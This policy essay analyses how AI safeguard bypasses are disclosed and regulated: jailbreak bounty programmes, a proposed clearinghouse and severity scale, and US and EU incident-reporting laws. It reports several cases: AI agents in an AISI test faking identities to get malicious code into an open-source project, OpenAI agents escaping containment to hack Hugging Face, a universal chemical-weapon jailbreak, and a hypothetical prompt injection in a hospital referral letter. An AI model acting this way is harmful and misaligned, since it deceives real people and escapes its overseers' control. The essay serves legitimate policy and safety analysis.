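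Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. At exactly 99%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

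CAISI tested the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, although CAISI's own department had treated the old ones as a reason to shut the product down. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Lutnick confirmed on X. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

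Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to give them its new safeguards to test. These terms resemble a reporting duty, but they came out of a private negotiation, and other developers can't tell from them what the government expects.

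**A scale for severity.** Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and combines scores on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
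- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find the technique?

The scores add up to a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the bypass is more dangerous when combined with other unfixed flaws, as happened with CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated informational.

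Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably get that zero, because other models could do the same work. The framework would then give its lowest rating to the report that caused the shutdown. That may well be the right rating, but a government is unlikely to accept it from the company concerned. An institute with access to the model and its competitors could score the bypass independently, and CAISI is well placed to do this.

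### A test that reached real people

AISI caused an incident of its own in the summer. It ran 122 cybersecurity challenges with models that had internet access and whose safeguards developers had lowered for testing. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten runs. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

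In the worst case, an agent created several fake identities to get malicious code approved for a public open-source project. It also contacted people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI said it had seen no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI published this on 4 August and named the models, which it had rarely done before. The behaviour was a flaw in the models, and AISI's decision to leave internet access open turned it into an incident. Anthropic stressed the permissive conditions and the lack of specific limits on internet use. It also said it was still gathering details from AISI, so the company didn't have all the details when AISI published. AISI was still right to publish quickly, because people outside the test had been targets and needed to know.

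### What software disclosure can teach about bypasses

The institutes' testers can't find every bypass, and outsiders who find them need somewhere to report them. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how to manage those reports in a joint blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Kate S, who leads the NCSC's research on the security of AI, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote the post.

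They started from the NCSC's toolkit for software disclosure and AISI's experience judging one of Gray Swan's competitions, according to Professional Security. They proposed principles for bounty programmes, which pay for reports of safeguard bypasses, and for disclosure programmes, which accept them without payment.

Much of the reporting stage carries over from software. The NCSC toolkit recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that a report reaches someone who can fix the problem, which works equally well for a chatbot. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the NCSC advises developers to define the programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to look for more, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. Unique IDs are especially useful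 for models because their answers vary.

The later stages carry over poorly, and Kate S and Kirk left them as questions for research. They asked how developers should fix reported weaknesses, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where someone will use the model. They also asked how companies could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another, what would motivate people to take part, and how public such programmes should be.

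They added that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Their advice to get ordinary security processes in order first is good for a start-up with one security engineer, but it gives Google or Meta less reason to delay.

### The case that the system is broken

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, were much more critical in AI Frontiers in August 2026. They argue that finders often have no way to report a jailbreak, that the main routes available silence them, and that developers judge the severity of reports by private rules.

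Barton-Cooper tried one such route. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, but he still found that companies disputed how severe the flaws were and set their own timetables for fixing them.

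Only OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same attack works on its model. CERT/CC was useful in April 2025 because it passed this kind of information between companies.

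Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks has much better terms. Anyone may submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on a date with Anthropic, and warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the better terms, since biological weapons are no less dangerous than cyberattacks. The timing supports their conclusion, because Anthropic opened the programme after the Fable 5 order.

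Their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for lawsuits is less well supported. Having too few staff to handle reports would explain SpaceXAI's silence equally well. They also think developers can usually fix a reported jailbreak, whereas Google says such problems need long-term work. Anthropic's experience in 2025 supports both views, because some weaknesses needed a patch and one needed a new architecture.

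They want developers to make four changes now:

- Non-disclosure agreements should let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and should always allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their rules for grading severity and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
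- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for this.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who the finders are, grade their reports by a common standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on severity and time to fix. The idea resembles the Disclosure Coordination Center that Stanford CRFM called for in 2025.

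Simultaneous warnings would have prevented the uneven notice in CERT/CC's April 2025 case. Regular statistics would fill in what the companies left out of their accounts of the institutes' tests. But identity checks would deter finders who want to stay anonymous, which CERT/CC and FLARE-AI both allow. Since June 2026, developers have also had good reason to worry about a procedure that tells the government about a bypass at the same time as the company. The proposal would be easier to accept if officials had to discuss a report with the developer before acting on it, except in an emergency.

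### How well a state tester passes on flaws

AISI and CAISI have advantages that neither CERT/CC nor a private clearinghouse could easily match. They see safeguards before release, along with internal documents that help them target likely weak points. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent required people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents. The institutes can also test fixes, as AISI did repeatedly with OpenAI and CAISI did with Fable 5. CERT/CC's notes on chatbots don't include this step.

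This arrangement works very well for a flaw in one partner's product, but less well for everyone else. CERT/CC published a note to tell customers and competitors about a shared weakness, while the institutes mostly shared their findings only with the developer. A bypass that depends on one company's confidential design may not matter to others, but more general techniques probably do. The institutes could warn other developers about a type of weakness without naming the product where they found it.

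The institutes also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI has called on the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and wants CAISI strengthened. Its support is useful, but a tester that relies on a company's support will find it harder to publish results that embarrass that company. I have seen no sign that either institute has suppressed such a result, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if one had.

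CAISI, the American institute, belongs to the same department as the bureau that took Fable 5 off the market. The bureau's order followed Amazon's report, and nobody has suggested that it used anything CAISI learned in confidence. Even so, a company's lawyers may now hesitate before giving CAISI a full list of known weaknesses. A published rule against using test findings for enforcement would reassure them, but unless it had an exception for emergencies, it would also stop officials from acting on a very dangerous result.

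AISI's problem is getting access to new models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The White House had reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). As of October, the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models before release, so it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

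AISI can still test a model after its release, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that by then the developer can no longer change the safeguards before anyone relies on them. AISI could test a public chatbot as any outside finder would, but it couldn't test Mythos 5.1 this way because the model was available only to selected organisations in the United States.

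## US incident-reporting laws and disclosed AI flaws

The AI institutes learn about flaws because developers let them test their models. Some companies are also legally required to report incidents to a government, or soon will be. In the United States, these duties come mainly from a federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and three state laws on the most advanced AI models. Almost all of them begin only after an attacker has broken into a system or someone has suffered harm. A developer that learns privately of a dangerous flaw in its model usually doesn't have to report it under these laws.

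### Who must report, and when

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require incident reports to CISA. Three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, apply to companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A stock-market rule also requires listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents.

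| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does a flaw without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (2024 draft rule, not yet in force) | Larger organisations in 16 sectors, and some others such as hospitals | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | No |
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if the model deceives its developer |
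| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only if the model deceives its developer |
| SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Only if the model deceives its developer |
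| Stock-market rule (2023) | Listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | No |

The three state laws also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

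The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the stock-market rule so that investors would hear about attacks that could affect a company's value. The rule covers material incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, that affect the company's own information systems. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident, so it falls outside the rule.

### The federal law on critical infrastructure

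Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, but it imposes no duty on companies until CISA publishes a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. After two more missed targets, it sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on 11 November. CISA doesn't seem to have published the rule in the Federal Register since.

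The National Law Review (2026) expects the CIRCIA rule to take effect early in 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Other organisations may do so voluntarily.

The details are therefore known only from the draft, which CISA may have changed. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

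CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply with the draft (Mondaq, 2026). An organisation would be covered if it operates in one of 16 sectors, such as healthcare, finance or information technology, and is too big to count as a small business. Hospitals, communications providers and some defence contractors would be covered whatever their size (Poireault, 2026). A large AI developer would probably be covered as part of the information technology sector.

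The draft has a two-step test. First, the event must be one that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. Second, it must be substantial, which means at least one of the following:

- a large leak of confidential information, or major damage to data or to people's access to it
- serious harm to the organisation's safety or its ability to recover
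- a major interruption to its work
- a serious breach that came through another company, such as a cloud provider

The word "actually" excludes flaws that could cause damage but haven't. A company doesn't have to report an unexploited bug in its photo viewer, or an email agent that has leaked only a tester's own messages. The one exception to the requirement for a substantial incident is that an organisation that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, however minor the attack.

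The 72 hours begin when the organisation reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred. The organisation must then send updates until the incident is over. According to Poireault, it would also have to keep the relevant records for two years, and CISA could issue a subpoena to an organisation that failed to report. In return, the public couldn't obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests and the government couldn't use them as evidence in enforcement cases.

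CIRCIA could still bring some AI flaws to CISA's attention, because attackers will exploit them against companies that the rule covers. But a victim may know only that an AI assistant behaved strangely. CISA's voluntary reporting form, updated on 9 November, has categories for malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders. Companies reporting a prompt injection would have to fit it into one of those categories, and they could easily choose different ones. If CISA uses a similar form under the final rule, a separate category for attacks on AI models would make such reports much easier to find and compare.

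### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. New York's RAISE Act originally defined incidents more broadly, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template.

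The definition of a critical safety incident is the same in all three, as a comparison of the texts shows. They are available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final New York bill from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Any one of four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
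2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

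Only the fourth event can be reportable before anyone gets hurt, and it is narrow. It would cover a model that hides its actions from the developer's monitoring software during ordinary work, but not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. It also doesn't cover a safeguard bypass, because the model must deceive its developer, and in a bypass a user deceives the model.

This structure also weakens the 24-hour duty. The duty applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, so there must already be an incident. If a developer's staff read a conversation and suspect that a user is about to attack people, they should call the police, but these provisions wouldn't require it.

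The states also count their deadlines from different points. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence on 1 March 2027 that its model helped someone carry out a mass poisoning, and confirms it on 11 March. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so its report is probably due on 4 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so if discovery means confirmation, the report is due there on 26 March.

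Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the attorney general can seek fines only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill has the same limits as New York's.

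California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Until these summaries are published, outsiders will have little idea how often companies report incidents.

### The incident that didn't count

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That seems consistent with the law's wording, since a breach that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only under the fourth reportable event, which requires the model to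 deceive its developer. The agents that contacted real people during AISI's tests this summer would probably fall short of the threshold for the same reason.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the narrow law was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to cover monitoring for potential serious incidents while companies train and evaluate models (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A duty to monitor would help, but it would not by itself require companies to tell the state what they find.

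In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. If so, a threshold that excludes the year's best-known AI breach seriously limits the law's usefulness.

### A private report about biological weapons

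Suppose that in February 2027 a researcher finds a prompt that gets a leading chatbot to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It works in 18 of 20 attempts. She reports it privately to the developer, which finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used it. The developer has revenue well above $500 million, and people in all three states use its frontier model. Assume that CIRCIA's final rule is in force and matches the draft.

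The developer doesn't have to report the bypass under any of these laws. No one has jeopardised an information system, so CIRCIA doesn't apply. No one has died or been injured, and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so there is no critical safety incident. The bypass may well create a catastrophic risk, as the states define it, but they require reports only of incidents.

The state laws still limit what the developer can say, because all three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could break that rule if it announced that its next model's biological safeguards withstand every known attack while the researcher's wording still worked.

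Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for not following it. This applies in California now, in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from 2028. If a company's framework says it will tell CAISI about any serious bypass of its biological safeguards within ten days, a state attorney general can enforce that promise. Few companies have a reason to make such a promise voluntarily, though customers and investors could ask them to.

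An employee could also take the matter to the state. Gluck notes that SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about developer activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger. That protection doesn't extend to the outside researcher.

A researcher whose finding isn't a critical safety incident could still use the public reporting form that California's SB 53 requires, but she would have to explain why the finding qualifies as one. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. The exemption from public-records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, so it is unclear whether it would protect a description of a flaw that hasn't caused one. She would do better to go to CERT/CC if the developer doesn't respond, and to leave the full wording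 out of anything she sends to the state.

### Changing one fact at a time

| What happens | CIRCIA (2024 draft) | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports the bypass, with no known misuse | No report | No report |
| A stranger uses it to get instructions but hurts nobody | No report | No report |
| A stranger uses it in an attack that seriously injures 60 people | Probably no report | The developer reports |
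| A thief copies the model's weights, with no injuries | The developer reports | No report |
| An attacker uses an AI assistant to disrupt a hospital, with no injuries | The hospital reports | No report |
| The same attack injures a patient | The hospital reports | Unclear |
| The assistant fails without an attacker and injures a patient | Probably no report | Unclear |

The second row shows the most worrying case, in which the developer knows that a stranger has used the bypass to get instructions for a biological weapon but has no duty to report it under these laws. The duty arises once an attack causes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer might argue that it has no duty, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere.

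A smaller attack is harder to judge. If ten people fall ill, one reading is that the catastrophic risk hasn't materialised, because such a risk involves more than 50 victims. Another is that any harm from a plan that could have reached that scale counts. The second reading suits a warning system better, and the state offices could say in guidance that they will follow it.

If someone steals a model's weights, they can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, so they don't need the researcher's bypass. Under the draft CIRCIA rule, the theft is a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the developer should report it to CISA within 72 hours. A publicly traded developer would also have to decide whether the theft was material to investors.

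The states would receive no report until someone was injured. One injury would be enough to require one, because the first of the four events has no minimum number of victims. But the injury may be hard to connect to the theft, since the developer can't see what the thief does with the copy. If the theft happened in December 2026, with CIRCIA's rule still unpublished, the developer would have no duty under any of these four laws to tell a government about the theft alone.

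Suppose a hospital schedules operations with an assistant built on the same model. An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter, the assistant deletes the schedule, and the hospital cancels operations for two days. Under the draft, the hospital must report this significant disruption to CISA. The developer probably doesn't have to report anything, because its own systems are working normally. Yet it is the company best placed to stop the same attack at other hospitals, and it will learn of the problem only if the hospital or CISA tells it.

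If the delay injures a patient, the developer has to decide whether there was a "loss of control of a frontier model", a phrase that none of the three laws defines. An outsider did take control of the assistant, but the developer could argue that the hospital's set-up failed and the model worked as usual. If the assistant makes a mistake with no attacker involved, CIRCIA's "without lawful authority" test probably isn't met either. Other rules, such as those for medical devices, might then apply.

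### Should serious unexploited flaws be reportable?

The biological example is the best argument for a wider reporting duty. With most software flaws, a government that learns of the flaw after the first attack can still warn everyone else. A report filed within 72 hours or 15 days of a successful biological attack may help investigators, but it comes too late to protect the victims.

California's legislature justified the law by writing that timely reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A reliable bypass gives such a capability to anyone who knows the wording, which is close to what worried the legislature. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises the expert report that preceded the law. The report suggested that developers might disclose the results of their internal attack tests,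 and it proposed a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines.

Reports of near-misses are useful in fields where accidents are rare and severe, because there are too few accidents to learn from. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that AI incident databases are limited to tangible harms and don't track vulnerabilities or near-misses, and argues for sharing safety information with trusted people in government and industry. A government that received a report about one chatbot could warn the companies behind competing chatbots, as CERT/CC did in April 2025.

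New York nearly adopted such a duty. The legislature's original RAISE Act covered several events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had followed. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, these included theft of the weights and the critical failure of technical controls. The theft of the weights would clearly have been reportable, and the researcher's bypass could well have been, as a failure of controls. The later amendment replaced this definition with California's.

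One good objection is that if developers had to report every harmful behaviour that testers like AISI's provoke, officials would struggle to spot the few that matter. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the main choices California has to make even under the present law. A second good objection is that emergency managers and financial regulators are unlikely to have many staff who can tell a dangerous bypass from a harmless one.

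A second objection is that a state office with a file of working bypasses would attract thieves, as Gold Eagle might, and three states with similar duties would create at least three such files. But the offices don't need the exact wording of a bypass. The present forms call for a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain statement. From a similar summary of a flaw, officials could learn what is at risk without the summary showing an attacker how to exploit it.

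The objection I find hardest to answer is that a legal duty to report known flaws gives a company a reason to learn about fewer of them. It could close its bounty programme, narrow its rules for outside researchers, or argue that a report isn't reproducible. The Fable 5 order makes this more likely, so a reporting duty, like a jailbreak clearinghouse, would need a rule that officials normally talk to the developer before they act.

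Companies can't entirely avoid looking for flaws, however. Large developers already have to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside testers, and the better ones would test their biological safeguards anyway. A narrow reporting duty is therefore workable. It could apply when a bypass involves one of the weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer has reproduced it, and the developer hasn't fixed it within two weeks. The time limit would reward quick fixes and reduce the number of reports. A developer with reason to think the bypass worked on other companies' models would have to report it at once, because its own fix wouldn't protect their users.

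CAISI would be a better recipient than the state offices, since its staff could test the bypass. All three state laws already allow for this, because a developer may meet its state reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, but no such standard exists for AI flaws. The EU's new reporting duty for software makers wouldn't be a model either, because it applies to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and nobody has exploited the researcher's bypass.

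New York could probably require reports of serious flaws before California does, because the RAISE Act lets the new office add reporting requirements by regulation if they would improve safety and transparency. Developers might challenge such a rule in court, and they would have a fair argument, since the amendment had just removed the wider definition. California would need its legislature to act. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only to those that determine which models and developers the law covers.

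## EU reporting duties: the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products in general. Since 11 September 2026, it has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, starting with a warning within 24 hours. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and will later require the same of makers of high-risk AI systems. Neither law requires companies to report a dangerous flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

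### What a manufacturer must report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report two kinds of event.

The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A tester who attacks an assistant from her own account isn't malicious, so her report doesn't trigger the duty. But the definition sets no minimum damage, and one victim is enough, a much lower threshold than in the American state laws on frontier AI.

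The second is a severe incident, meaning one that harms or could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, or that puts or could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. If an intruder breaks into the server that an AI company uses to send updates to its desktop app, the company probably has to report it even if the intruder changed nothing, because he could have sent malicious code to every user.

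| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | The event, and the EU countries where the company knows the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | The general nature of the vulnerability or incident, and what the company has done and users can do |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Severity, impact, the fix, and anything known about the attacker |
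| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and mitigation |

A company becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting it. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) takes this test from guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July. Without the test, any vague customer complaint would start the 24-hour reporting deadline. The test gives AI companies some extra time, because staff may need many attempts to tell a prompt injection from an ordinary model mistake.

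The 14-day deadline for the final report suits ordinary software better than models, because it starts when a measure becomes available, and a flaw in a model's behaviour may never be completely fixed. Including "mitigating" measures helps, since a filter that blocks one wording of an attack probably qualifies, but the final report would then be due while other wordings still worked. If the company finds no measure at all, the final report never falls due, though the response team can ask for an interim one.

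The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability and anything they can do to reduce the risk. If it doesn't do so in time, the response team may tell them itself. This duty to inform users could matter more to chatbot users than the reports to governments. Most of the companies in CERT/CC's April 2025 note on chatbots made no statement in it, and nothing obliged them to.

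### The platform opened on time

Companies file these reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform still wasn't running in late June, according to *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law. ENISA published the web address on 10 September and opened the platform the next day, when the reporting duty began.

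The company chooses which national response team receives its report, normally the one in the country where it makes most decisions about its products' cybersecurity. An American AI developer probably makes those decisions in California, so it would use the country where it has the most EU employees. A company with no EU office uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, then its distributor, then its users. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that choosing the wrong team may invalidate the notification, in which case the company has to file it again.

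ENISA normally receives the report at the same time as the response team, which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. The team also gives national market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the law. A company that reports therefore also alerts its regulator, without the protection that reports under CIRCIA will have in enforcement cases.

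The first version of the platform was in English only, and companies had to type each notification into a web form. The platform had no field for the time when the company became aware of the problem, so it set the 72-hour deadline at 48 hours after the early warning, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October. A company that sent its warning promptly could see its next report marked overdue while it still had most of a day left to file it. ENISA planned to correct this. It upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, but was still revising the documentation, so it isn't clear whether the upgrade fixed the deadline.

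The number of reports does not seem to be public. ENISA has to write a report on trends for a group of national authorities every two years, and the first is due by 11 September 2028. Even a good count might not show how many cases involve AI models, because ENISA's summary of the form mentions identifiers, severity and the nature of the exploit, but no field for AI.

Early reporting figures would probably be too low. TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting* (2026) describes an ENISA survey in which only 66% of respondents from small and medium-sized companies had heard of the law, and one in five weren't sure whether it applied to them.

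The maximum fine under the Cyber Resilience Act, which TechTarget presents as the penalty for failing to report, is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators may be unable to impose fines under the act for the first 15 months of the reporting duty, because the EU brought forward only that duty and the rules on bodies that certify products. The rest of the act, which seems to include the provisions on fines, starts on 11 December 2027.

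### Which AI products does the law cover?

The answer depends mainly on where the software runs, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, cyberresilienceact.eu's summary of the July guidance. Regulators are likely to follow that guidance, although it isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively.

The Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers an AI assistant installed on a device. Downloaded apps, browser extensions and programs that add an AI assistant to a code editor all count as products. The reporting duty also applies to products that went on sale before the law applied, but a company doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026.

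Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a model that runs remotely is part of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without the model and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its own responsibility. The law's introduction gives the example of a mobile app that needs a service developed by the app's maker. A leading chatbot's phone app fits that example closely, since it can't answer a question without the company's model. An exploited vulnerability in the hosted model should therefore be reportable as a vulnerability in the app.

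According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the Commission's March draft of the guidance, a general online service from another company doesn't normally count as the manufacturer's own remote processing. A model supplied this way is therefore normally outside the product, but the product is still covered. The law firm CMS says that a business that builds an AI model into its own product is a manufacturer under the law, whether it reaches the model through another company's programming interface or uses an open model. If hidden text makes the assistant leak data, the business can't avoid reporting by blaming the model.

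The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a chatbot available only through a web browser. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that software which runs remotely isn't a product merely because users can access it. The EU's NIS2 directive covers larger cloud providers and requires them to report significant incidents.

This exclusion matters less for the biggest chatbots, because their developers also offer apps. If an attacker exploits a model through the website, and the same model also serves the phone app, the vulnerability is in the app too. On that reading, the company must report it, although it could argue that the attack did not involve the product. The exclusion matters more for smaller companies that offer their chatbot only on a web page.

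**Open weights.** The law defines software as computer code. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) defines code as machine code or source code. A file of model weights is a long list of numbers, so it is arguably neither. But most developers publish weights with code that runs them, and that code is software.

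The developer must also supply the model commercially for the law to apply. A free model can still count as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other services or requires users to let it process their personal data for most purposes. If a free and open-source component is meant for other manufacturers to build into their products, the law covers the original developer only if it makes money from the component itself. Many open-weight models may not qualify for this exemption because their licences restrict use, which means they don't meet the law's definition of open-source software.

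The uncertainty about weights may not leave many products uncovered, because whoever builds an open model into a commercial product has to report exploited vulnerabilities anyway. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells manufacturers to report an exploited vulnerability in someone else's component once they confirm that it affects their own product. Nobody has to report an attack on a copy of the model that someone downloaded and set up themselves.

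That rule on components must be applied carefully to models. Attackers constantly use prompt injection against one product or another, and nearly every assistant built on a language model is open to it. If "the vulnerability" meant a model's general tendency to follow hidden text, every maker of these assistants would have to report immediately. It is more workable to read it as a specific attack route in one product, such as an email that makes an assistant send out files.

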